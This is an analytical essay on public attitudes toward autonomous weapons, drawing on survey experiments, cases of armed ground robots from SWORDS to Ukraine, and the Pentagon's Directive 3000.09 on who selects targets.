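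Beliefs about mistakes cannot fully explain why people prefer a human pilot. Even when the researchers stated that the risks were equal, about 87% chose the drone with a human pilot. In the separate survey, people who estimated the risks as roughly equal also tended to prefer the pilot.

That 87% figure is weak evidence of how strongly people felt, because even a slight preference for a human pilot is enough to decide between two drones that are equally likely to kill the wrong people. When the human pilot carried a modestly higher risk to civilians, most people chose the machine. For many respondents, then, the preference for a human seems to have been a tie-breaker.

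In the unequal-risk groups, about 39% of one and 34% of the other still chose the remote-controlled drone, although the researchers had told them that it was more likely to misidentify civilians. Psychologists call this pattern algorithm aversion, meaning that people prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the human's is worse. It can start after people see an algorithm make a mistake, since they forgive human mistakes more readily. Its causes vary by field. Patients, for example, tend to prefer a doctor because they doubt that an algorithm can account for what is unusual about them.

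Some of these respondents may have objected to the autonomous drone on principle. Others may not have believed the figures, which would be reasonable, since nobody has a record of real autonomous drone strikes from which to calculate such a risk. Making the human pilot's disadvantage much larger had no clear effect on the group's size, as one would expect if many of its members were not weighing the risks at all. But people who distrusted the smaller figure may have distrusted the larger one too.

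### Accountability and dignity

Naming accountable officers made no significant difference, even though many people expect responsibility to be less clear with autonomous drones. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, the same researchers found that 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone, and 55% thought it would be harder to assign moral responsibility. Yet these beliefs did not predict which drone people preferred, and few respondents in the main experiment mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice. People seem to recognise the problem when someone raises it, as they did in the Ipsos poll, but they don't seem to base their preference on it. Another possible explanation is that a sentence about accountable officers did not reassure those who were worried.

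A month later, the researchers surveyed the original participants again, this time about dignity, and 836 responded. They rated how far they agreed that even terrorists should be treated with dignity, and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans. They also judged whether an automated method of execution would violate a prisoner's dignity more seriously. The researchers averaged the three answers into a score for concern about dignity.

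People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. However, the second statement is close to a direct question about autonomous weapons, so some connection was almost inevitable. The connection also depended on the risks. When the human pilot was even modestly more likely to misidentify civilians, many people with high scores were willing to accept the autonomous drone.

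In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a remote-controlled drone and by an autonomous one. But 41% thought killing by a computer program was less ethical. So some people see a moral difference but don't think of it as a matter of dignity, the term philosophers and diplomats often use. In the main experiment, one participant wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". Others wanted somebody who could feel compassion or decide not to fire.

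Dignity mattered more in an earlier Dutch study. *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems* (Arai and Matsumoto, 2023) reports that respondents in that study thought autonomous weapons showed less respect for human dignity than human-controlled drones. They also felt more anxious about autonomous weapons, even though they judged the actions of both equally harmful and equally fair. Arai and Matsumoto doubt that anxiety is a moral value, but the Dutch result is further evidence that part of the aversion is unrelated to expected harm.

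### Results from other countries

Arai and Matsumoto ran an experiment in Japan and analysed the 445 responses that passed their quality checks. Respondents had to decide how to fight a battle in a foreign city. Sending soldiers would kill or injure 10 people on their own side, 100 enemy combatants and 100 enemy civilians. Using autonomous weapons would reduce their own side's casualties to zero and the enemy's to 100 in total.

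The researchers expected people to avoid the autonomous weapons, but people tended to favor them. People were also no more willing to use remote-controlled weapons than autonomous ones in the same scenario. Men were more willing than women to use the weapons, while age made no clear difference. The autonomous weapons halved the enemy's casualties and spared everyone on the respondent's own side, so the tendency to favor them shows little about how people view autonomy itself. The comparison with remote-controlled weapons is more informative, and its result does not match the strong preference for a human pilot among Americans.

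Participants in the American experiment could have been unusually permissive because they were all American and the targets were terrorists. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, joined by Anja Dahlmann, have since tested both possibilities in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries. The effect of error rates on opinion therefore does not seem to be peculiar to Americans.

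*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey. Between January and March 2026, Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries for the study how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from studying satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. People in every country rated that last use lowest. The table compares its ratings with those for a use that leaves the attack to people and for a general statement about machines and killing. All figures are averages on a seven-point scale, so 4 is the midpoint.

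| Country | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | AI system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
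| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. People agreed strongly that machines should never decide over life and death by themselves, yet they gave a machine that destroys enemy units by itself a middling rating or better. The average fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. The wording may explain part of this, since a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units" could bring to mind a gun that shoots down missiles rather than a robot that hunts soldiers. Jungherr and colleagues expect that people with principled objections would have opposed an offensive weapon more.

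Although the averages are near the midpoint, ratings of the autonomous system varied widely, especially in the United States and the United Kingdom, so many people must have been far more hostile or more favourable than the average. The averages may also make the public look more tolerant than it is, because across the nine countries people with stronger principled objections were more likely to give no rating. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, against 6.6% in China.

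The researchers measured principled opposition with three statements, including the one in the table. It was almost unrelated to people's support for military AI in general. It was related to lower support for the autonomous system, but less strongly than general attitudes to technology were. People one standard deviation above average in principled opposition rated the system about 0.17 of a point lower, other things being equal. People one standard deviation above average in their belief that AI benefits society rated it about 0.74 of a point higher. Those who saw greater risks in AI also rated the system higher, perhaps because they did not want their country to lack a powerful technology that its enemies might have. These are correlations, so they do not show that changing someone's view of AI would change their view of the weapon.

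### Is the opposition a taboo?

A taboo in the strict sense should hold even when breaking it would produce a better result. Most of the Americans in the drone experiment were not following a taboo by this standard, since they preferred the autonomous drone when it was safer for civilians.

Surveys can detect something closer to a taboo with other weapons. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 Americans to judge military strikes that varied in weapon, expected civilian casualties and effectiveness. Casualties mattered most, but when casualties and effectiveness were equal, people preferred cyber attacks, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often supported a strike with a weapon they favoured over a more effective or less deadly strike with one they disliked.

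Autonomous weapons were not among the six types, but the drone experiment allows a rough comparison. At equal risk, people clearly preferred the weapon with a human operator, just as Allison and colleagues found preferences between types of weapon that casualties could not explain. When the human-operated weapon posed a greater risk to civilians, only about a third to two-fifths still preferred it. If there is a taboo, only this minority seems to hold it, and some of them may have disbelieved the risk figures rather than followed a rule.

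The test may be too strict, since even opposition to nuclear weapons does poorly on it. A reader's comment under Carpenter's article on Duck of Minerva cites a survey experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino, in which a nuclear strike was twice as likely as a conventional one to destroy a Syrian laboratory but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Of the Americans surveyed, 39% preferred the nuclear strike. Governments can observe a prohibition that many of their citizens would abandon in a survey, so these results cannot rule out a taboo among states.

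The evidence suggests that members of the public object to autonomous weapons for different reasons. Horowitz and Sarah Maxey reach a similar view in *Morally opposed?* (2026), according to Jungherr and colleagues. Some opponents are convinced that humans must not be removed from life-and-death decisions, while others object because of the results they expect. A plain poll counts both groups as opponents, although a more accurate weapon would satisfy only the second.

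Opposition that depends on error rates can be well founded. If autonomous weapons misidentify more civilians than human operators do, people are right to oppose them, and the technology may never do better than humans in a crowded village. But a campaign that relies only on the weapons' mistakes could lose much of its support if the mistakes became rarer. Rosendorf and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to also argue that automated killing is wrong in itself.

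People who object to autonomous weapons because they might make mistakes could also consistently accept a homing missile and reject a robot, if they trusted the missile to hit the target its crew had chosen but did not trust the robot to choose one. None of these surveys asked the same people to judge both. Carpenter deliberately directed respondents' attention to future autonomous weapons in her 2013 poll, and in 2016 Horowitz suggested that researchers compare attitudes to those weapons with attitudes to others. Without that comparison, the polls cannot show whether the public has overlooked the sea mine or would also object to it if asked.

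## Do people object to the autonomy, or to the robot with a gun?

People have objected strongly to armed robots that could not fire on their own. The US Army, two Californian cities and six robot makers backed away from weapons that a person would have controlled remotely. Some of the resistance to "killer robots" must therefore concern something other than autonomy, and people may object less to a homing missile simply because it doesn't look or behave like a robot.

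### Robots with a person at the trigger

The US Army's SWORDS was a tracked robot about three feet high that carried a light machine gun. In 2005, officials insisted in the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* that it was not the autonomous killer robot of science fiction. It fired only when an operator had identified a target on the robot's video feed and pressed a button. Bob Quinn of Foster-Miller, the manufacturer, said the only difference between the operator and any other soldier was that the operator's weapon was up to half a mile away.

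Three of the robots went to Iraq in 2007, where soldiers had orders to keep them in fixed positions behind sandbags. The magazine article *Gun-toting robots* lists "involuntary movements" among the reasons and adds that a child with a baseball bat could easily have defeated the machine. Quinn told National Defense that senior Army leaders were uneasy about safety. He asked why a mobile weapon that was not allowed to move shouldn't just be put on a tripod.

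The press soon turned the involuntary movements into a story about rebellion. Kevin Fahey, the Army's program executive officer for ground forces, said in 2008 that the gun had "started moving when it was not intended to move". The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) jokingly described a thwarted uprising of "kill-droids". Patel (2008), in *Army brings armed robots home from Iraq over control issues*, reported that the robots were on their way home and quoted an Army warning that after one really bad incident it can take 10 or 20 years to try again. But a Wired post, *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), reported that the robots had not left Iraq, and traced one of the movements to a motor that overheated and shut off, letting the robot slide down a slope.

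No software was choosing whom to shoot, and the Army worried that a fault might swing a loaded gun towards its own soldiers. This concerns human control, but better engineering could address it without changing who decides to fire. The sandbags also addressed it, by turning the robot into a remote-controlled gun on a stand.

When police in Dallas used a robot to kill a suspect in July 2016, a person clearly made the decision. Micah Johnson had shot five police officers dead and wounded nine others and two civilians. After hours of failed negotiation, police sent in a remote-controlled robot with a pound of C4 explosive and detonated it beside him. David Brown, the police chief, said the decision was his, according to KFYO, a Texas radio station. It was apparently the first time American police had killed a suspect this way.

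Criminologist David Klinger told Jacobo (2016), in *Robot Bomb Used to Kill Dallas Suspect*, that the robot made "perfect sense". DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) reported that some civil liberties advocates worried about the precedent. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers, CBS News reported in *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*.

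San Francisco tried to write such a precedent into policy. A new Californian law required police departments to get approval for certain equipment, and on 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for lethal force in extreme circumstances. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) ruled out firearms. Trained officers would steer the robot, which could carry an explosive charge, and only the chief or one of two senior deputies could authorise its use as a potentially deadly weapon.

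A week later the board reversed itself. The Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) reported that protesters had gathered outside City Hall with signs that read "We all saw that movie… No Killer Robots". Dean Preston, a supervisor who had opposed the policy from the start, said the city should be reducing police violence, not giving officers new tools to kill people. Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) reported that Gordon Mar, who switched sides, had grown uncomfortable with the example the policy would set for other cities. The Associated Press called the vote for a ban unanimous, whereas San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now* (2022) put it at 8 to 3. The board also sent the question back to a committee, so it could still allow lethal robots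 later. Across the bay, Oakland's police had wanted robots with shotguns but settled for pepper spray after public opposition.

The San Francisco policy required a senior officer's approval and a human operator, which is more human control than many proposed rules for autonomous weapons would require. Opponents still called the machines killer robots. Some of them warned about the automation of policing, perhaps because they expected remote control to lead to something worse. But Preston objected to police killing people, and that objection would also apply to a new kind of rifle.

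### The robot makers' pledge and the dogs with guns

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, and five other companies promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help anyone else to do so. Their open letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, covers machines that are "remotely or autonomously operated", so the promise applies whether a person or the robot decides to fire. The companies objected to weapons on robots that anyone can buy and that can walk into places where people live and work. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

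They also had a commercial reason. People had been attaching weapons to store-bought robots, and Robert Playter, then head of Boston Dynamics, said in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) that society would accept the technology only if the public could trust it. A company that hopes to sell robots as workmates and household companions has good reason to keep guns off them, whether or not a person controls the gun. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign concerned mainly with autonomy, still reported the letter prominently in *Robotics industry takes a stand*.

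The pledge bound only its signatories. Analytics Insight noted that Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells four-legged robots mainly to armed forces and governments, did not sign. By December 2022, according to Michigan Tech (2022), a Chinese company had shown a robot dog that carried a machine gun on its back and could be delivered by drone.

In *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo* (2026), the chief legal officer of Boston Dynamics told a committee of the US Congress about more recent cases. He cited reports of four-legged robots with machine guns at a joint military exercise in Cambodia, and predicted that agile robots would eventually be useful on the battlefield. He also said that the Pentagon had put Unitree, a Chinese signatory of the pledge, on its list of Chinese military companies, and that a flame-throwing robot dog on sale in the United States was obviously a Unitree machine under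 another name. If Unitree knowingly supplied the robot for that purpose, it broke the pledge. But Boston Dynamics competes with Unitree, and Fiorillo was asking Congress for help against Chinese rivals.

He did not say who controlled the guns in Cambodia. Who controlled them may not matter much to someone frightened by a robot dog with a machine gun.

### South Korea's sentry gun

The dispute over the SGR-A1 is about autonomy. Samsung Techwin, a South Korean company, developed this sentry gun in the 2000s to watch the border with North Korea. It is one of the three sentry guns in SIPRI's survey and consists of a machine gun with cameras on a fixed mount. It has no legs or face, and it cannot follow anyone.

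Early press reports and some later studies described an automatic mode in which the gun could fire without an operator. In 2010 a company spokesman denied this, saying that the robot could keep watch automatically but could not automatically fire on what it detected. On this official account, a soldier decides whether to fire. Both accounts could be partly true if the designers built such a mode and the army had it removed or forbade its use. South Korea has disclosed little about the gun, and there is no confirmed case of it shooting anyone on its own.

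Critics have long called the SGR-A1 one of the first killer robots, even though it looks more like a security camera than a soldier. So people can object to a machine's autonomy even when the machine has hardly any of the features that made SWORDS or the robot dogs alarming.

### Who fires Ukraine's gun robots?

Ukraine now uses armed ground robots on a far larger scale than SWORDS, which officers put behind sandbags. It carried out its first documented assault by robots alone in December 2024, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. *Russian men v Ukrainian robots* (Tucker, 2025) describes a larger attack that a reporter watched in the Kharkiv region a few weeks later. More than five robots, at least one with a heavy machine gun, advanced on a Russian trench while soldiers a few kilometres behind steered them with joysticks and watched through a drone overhead.

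In most accounts since then, people do the firing. In a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished in 2026, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Afghan said that the robots could move by themselves and detect the enemy, but that an operator decided when to open fire. He said many of the limits on autonomy were self-imposed for reasons of ethics and humanitarian law, and warned that a robot might pick out the wrong person or attack a civilian. DroneXL (2026) states that every armed ground robot Ukraine had deployed needed a person to authorise lethal force. The BBC was more cautious, describing the robots as remote-controlled "in most cases".

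The word "autonomous" causes some confusion. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Get Weapons Turrets to Hunt Russian Infiltration Teams* (2026) describes a grenade-launcher turret on a robot that drives "autonomously" towards Russian positions, but an executive at the manufacturer says in the article that two operators, 20 to 50 kilometres away, drive it through the woods. The turret can also run "autonomously" for 48 hours, which probably refers to its endurance. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports a real advance in autonomy: a robot drove nearly 20 kilometres without an operator's intervention. However, soldiers had scanned the route beforehand, and the robot's software handled driving, not shooting.

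Outsiders can only partly check these claims. Tucker saw operators at work, but most of the other evidence comes from Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, who have reason to stress human control. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that a weapon working without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. A robot that fired by itself might therefore be hard to identify afterwards.

People under fire may not know that a robot is shooting at them. After a Ukrainian assault with heavy machine guns in the summer of 2026, soldiers said that in intercepted radio messages, Russians reported machine-gun fire without realising that it came from robots, according to Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack near Dobropillia in which operators used three flying drones and two gun robots to kill a squad of five Russians.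 The sight of a robot need not be what makes such an attack disturbing.

In Ukraine, the military seems much more wary of letting robots decide to fire than of giving them guns. Necessity explains much of this, since Ukraine is short of soldiers, drones make any movement near the front deadly, and a commander can replace a robot more easily than a trained infantryman. Remote-controlled robots can still fail. In November 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones stopped them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026).

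The restraint may not last. The Lowy Institute reports that the Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid has added software that helps operators detect people at longer range. According to the BBC, the company's longer-term plan is to build a robot that travels to a place by itself, watches for enemy soldiers, engages them if necessary and returns. Another manufacturer, Tencore, expected demand for about 40,000 ground robots in 2026, with at least 10–15% of them (4,000 to 6,000) armed. As with Ukraine's flying drones, a software update might be enough to let the robot decide to fire instead of its operator.

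### Human-like machines, films and the wording of questions

Jason Millar and AJung Moon, who both study the ethics of robots, suggest in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* that people's judgements of armed robots may depend partly on how the robots are presented. They describe two effects. The first is emotional priming, in which a feeling such as anger or disgust carries over into a moral judgement. In one experiment they cite, people who had first watched a bully beat up a teenager recommended harsher punishment for somebody else whose negligence had caused an injury. A poll that mentions terrorists could likewise make people angry enough to approve of almost any weapon.

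The second effect, anthropomorphic framing, encourages people to think of a machine as a person. Participants in another experiment chatted with a robot called Robovie, which later wrongly denied them a $20 prize. Half said that Robovie was conscious, and 73% said that it could think. They held it less accountable than a human but more accountable than a vending machine. Kate Darling asked people to crush a small insect-like robot with a mallet, and they hesitated longer if she had first told them a story about it.

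It is hard to predict from this whether people would like an armed robot more or less. A robot that seems to have a mind may look more like a murderer, and people may blame it for a death as they would never blame a missile. But Millar and Moon also expect that calling a robot a guard or protector could arouse sympathy for it. They warn too of a "Terminator Bias", in which people who are asked a question without context picture a killer robot from a film.

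Opponents of armed robots use film imagery, as the protest signs in San Francisco show, but so do supporters. Noone reports that Ukraine's military announced a competition for new robot designs with a computer-generated picture of Terminator-like robots shooting at human-shaped targets. The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants a humanoid robot in combat within six months, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). Robert Tollast, a land-warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, doubts that humanoids will reach the front soon and thinks four-legged robots are much more likely to, according to BBC Science Focus' *These terrifying robots could be the future of war*. Humanoids are heavy and expensive, and they often fall over.

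None of the machines in the earlier cases had a human shape, so that cannot explain the resistance to them. SWORDS ran on tracks, and police robots are mostly bomb-disposal equipment. If people thought of these machines as human-like, it must have been because the machines moved or because everyone called them robots.

In her 2013 poll, Carpenter randomly assigned people to one of two wordings. One asked about "robotic weapons" and a campaign against "fully autonomous weapons", and the other about "lethal robots" and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The wording made no difference to the results, which is good evidence that the phrase "killer robots" did not create the opposition she found. But both versions said the weapons would make targeting and firing decisions independently, and neither included a picture. The poll therefore could not show whether a machine with legs repels people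 more than a gun on a stand, or whether films had already shaped their answers.

A 2012 study by Moon and two colleagues came closer to separating form from autonomy. They asked people about a Predator drone whose remote operator decided when to release its missiles, and about a version of the same aircraft that would select targets by itself. People tended to judge the remote-controlled version on practical grounds, such as the safety of soldiers. Some who accepted it on those grounds rejected the autonomous version on principle, saying that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. The aircraft was the same in both cases, so its appearance cannot explain the shift.

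Millar and Moon acknowledge weaknesses in their study. Everyone answered the question about remote control first, and only that question mentioned keeping human pilots out of danger. But the experiment with two drones over a village, which also kept the type of machine constant, supports the same conclusion. People seem to object to autonomy itself, though they can also dislike an armed robot for other reasons.

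### How an armed robot differs from a homing missile

Some of those other reasons are better than a fear that comes from films, because a robot with a gun does differ from a missile. One can test whether a difference concerns autonomy by imagining that a remote operator controls the robot's trigger and asking whether the difference remains.

| Difference | Robot with a gun | Homing missile | Does it remain if a person fires the robot? |
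|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Can return, reload and go out again | Destroys itself | Yes |
| Persistence | Can guard a position for weeks | Usually flies for minutes at most | Yes |
| Repeated fire | Can attack many targets on one outing | Strikes once | Yes |
| Usual target | Often individual people | Mostly aircraft, ships and vehicles | Yes |
| Policing | Can enter a building or patrol a street | Has no realistic police use | Yes |

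None of the five differences is itself about autonomy. The Harpy chooses its own targets but has only one of the five, persistence. Ukraine's robots can have all the military differences even when a soldier with a joystick decides every shot.

Whether a robot is suited to police work matters more than whether it returns from an attack. Soldiers may generally attack enemy combatants for being combatants, but police may normally kill only to stop a grave threat to life. Someone can therefore accept a robot with a gun at the front and reject it in San Francisco without contradiction, even if a person controls it in both places. The same person could also accept a homing missile, since nobody proposes that police use one.

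A weapon aimed at individual people raises a further problem, because a person can surrender in ways that would not easily show up in a warship's radar echo. A remote-controlled robot can be better than a missile in this respect. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2025 two Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian ground robots and drones whose pilot was miles away. Nobody's life depended on the robot firing first, so the operator could wait. An autonomous robot could wait too, but its software would have to recognise the surrender.

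A robot's ability to stay in place and fire repeatedly also matters more once software controls the trigger. Ukraine's Third Army Corps said that one robot with a machine gun had held off Russian forces for 45 days, with light maintenance and a fresh charge every two days. An operator had to decide whether to fire each time Russian soldiers approached. If the robot had fired by itself, a single order to guard the position could have authorised every shooting over those 45 days.

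## Does the difference lie in who selects the target?

The most common way to distinguish a homing missile from a robot that decides to fire is by who selected the target. A missile's crew chooses the target before firing, whereas the robot finds its own. The US Department of Defense based its policy on this difference in Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, and much of the international debate uses terms from the directive. The difference separates robots that fire on their own from most homing missiles, but not from the Harpy or the naval mine.

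### What the directive counts as autonomous

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks. A type of target, such as a certain model of tank, does not qualify.

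A weapon whose software determines when to fire is still only semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's sense, provided a person chose what it shoots at. The software may also find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and steer the weapon to them.

The directive explicitly classes "fire and forget" munitions, and those that lock on after launch, as semi-autonomous. This depends more on the crew than on the missile. The crew must use tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the targets they selected are in the seeker's view when it switches on, though the directive does not require certainty.

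The directive does not apply to unguided munitions, cyber weapons, munitions that an operator guides by laser or wire, or mines. Excluding laser-guided missiles makes sense, because a person directs them all the way to the target. But nobody directs a mine, and it appears to fit the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive does not explain why it excludes mines. They have long had their own rules, including a protocol to the CCW, so the Pentagon may have wanted to keep the two policies separate. That would be a sensible administrative reason, but it would not show a moral difference between a mine and a robot.

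### Five ways to attack a tank

Suppose a crew has seen an enemy tank beside a barn. The first weapon in the table is a missile that a person guides to that tank. Each later weapon differs slightly from the one before it, and the last is a robot that patrols and shoots people.

| Weapon | What a person chose | What remains for the machine | Status under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile that follows a laser beam | This tank, up to the moment of impact | Steering | Outside it |
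| Missile that locks on after launch | This tank | Finding the tank again | Semi-autonomous |
| Missile fired at a column of tanks | This column | Which tank to hit | Semi-autonomous |
| Munition that searches an area for hours | A type of tank, an area and a time limit | Whether to attack at all, what and when | Autonomous |
| Reusable robot that patrols and shoots people | A description of the enemy, an area and a period | Whom to shoot, when and how many | Autonomous |

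With the laser, the operator can steer the missile into an empty field if a family comes out of the barn. The crew of the second missile can no longer do that, and if another tank has pulled up beside the barn, the missile may strike that one instead of the tank they saw. But the crew did select a target, so it seems fair to call the result a miss rather than a choice by the missile.

Whether a weapon is autonomous in use depends as much on what the crew knew as on what the missile can do. If they fired the same missile at a wood where they only suspected tanks were hiding, they would have selected only a type of target and would be using the missile as an autonomous weapon. The directive covers this case by making commanders responsible for how they use a weapon as well as which weapon they use. Commanders may not use a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously without specific approval.

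When the crew fires at a column, the machine determines which tank is hit and therefore which soldiers die, so in one sense it has selected the target. The directive still attributes the choice to the person, and there is a good argument for this. If the crew has judged every tank in the column to be a proper target, picking one of them requires no further judgement. The argument is weaker when members of the group differ in ways that matter, for example if the column includes an ambulance or one tank's crew has climbed out with their hands up.

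A group of targets can also break up after a human has selected it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation, 20 minutes after scouts spotted it from the air. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. The article suggests that doing so would arguably break the link with the original human judgement.

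That link can weaken quickly. If the swarm takes off 20 minutes after the sighting, tanks that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where they were seen, a circle of about 314 square kilometres. An hour after the sighting, the circle covers more than 2,800 square kilometres and may include tanks that never belonged to the formation. By then, although the drones have not changed, an order to attack "the tanks we saw" has become, in practice, an order to attack any tank in the district.

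The fourth weapon starts with an order of that kind. Its users may not know whether there are any tanks in the area. Ukrainian intelligence attributes a similar weapon to Russia, a loitering munition called the V2U. According to Just Security, it can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved.

From the fourth weapon on, a person no longer selects the target, because the user has no particular tanks in mind. The directive draws its line in the same place, which is reasonable because before that point somebody has considered the actual things the weapon will attack, rather than only a description. But a crew can cross the line gradually by acting on older and older information, and the directive sets no limit on the information's age.

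The fourth and fifth weapons both select their own targets, so selection does not distinguish them. Anyone who objects to the patrolling robot because it selects its own targets must also object to the munition that hunts tanks, and to the Harpy, which armed forces have had since the 1990s. The robot's targets are people, and one order can cover any number of shootings, but neither fact concerns who selects the target. If a soldier had to pick out each person before the robot fired, the robot would belong in the same category as the second missile.

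This distinction lets someone consistently accept ordinary homing missiles and reject robots that decide to fire, but it doesn't justify keeping the Harpy and the naval mine as well.

### What the Pentagon requires of an autonomous weapon

The directive allows autonomous weapons only if three senior officials approve them before formal development begins and again before troops use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

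They must check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for instructions. The design and the plan for using it must also account for the risk to people and things that are not targets. Before the weapon enters service, it must be tested in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it, and lawyers must review it. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, surroundings or kinds of target requires a new review.

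The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review: semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode; supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks; and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force. For autonomous weapons, these exemptions cover only attacks on equipment, so here the directive does treat a weapon that targets people as more serious than one that targets equipment. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles under supervision is exempt, but a sentry gun that selects and fires at people is not, even if an operator can switch it off.

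The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and the text sets no time limit on the waiver. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, as AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over every weapon it covers. A commander could meet this requirement without a human in the loop by judging carefully where to send a weapon, for how long and against what, and then leaving it to find its targets. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right amount depends on the circumstances.

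The Pentagon's directive sets out how officials may approve a weapon that needs no operator once someone has activated it, and it contains no rule that an operator must always be in the loop. Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator had "always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

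The official may still have been right about current practice. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has fielded an offensive weapon that selects its own targets, though it says the Pentagon has never directly denied doing so. The Pentagon also doesn't disclose the results of its reviews, so outsiders have little way of knowing how strict they are. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the results, a spokesperson refused to comment on "any particular weapon system".

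### What counts as selecting?

Mark Gubrud, a physicist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, thinks the semi-autonomous category is far too broad, because almost any machine could qualify if a person merely nominates its targets. Suppose a robot finds a man with a rifle, identifies him as an enemy, tracks him and recommends an attack. An operator glances at the recommendation and taps "yes", and the robot picks the moment to fire. Under the directive, the operator has selected the target, even though the robot did nearly all the work. The manufacturer could then remove the approval step with a small change to the software.

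Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz defend treating autonomous weapons as a distinct category. Neither is neutral, since Scharre helped shape the original policy and Horowitz was the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision. In their 2015 paper, they argue that the distinction depends on whether a human decided to attack the specific targets, however much help the human had. A pilot who fires at a blip on a radar screen also relies on a machine to find and identify the aircraft. If that reliance made a weapon autonomous, the term would cover long-accepted guided munitions and no longer identify anything new.

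This answer works well for the pilot, who knows what he is attacking and has some reason to attack it, but less well for the operator who taps "yes" without looking. The directive requires screens that trained operators can readily understand, and training in how to exercise judgement, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon sets no minimum for how much the operator must know or how long he must think. If the tap were removed, the directive would treat the altered robot as a new autonomous weapon and require a review. This protects against an open change of policy, but a unit could avoid the review by quietly changing a setting.

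Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each target. If both accounts are right, the company and its customers are using the drones as semi-autonomous weapons, although the drones could operate without that decision.

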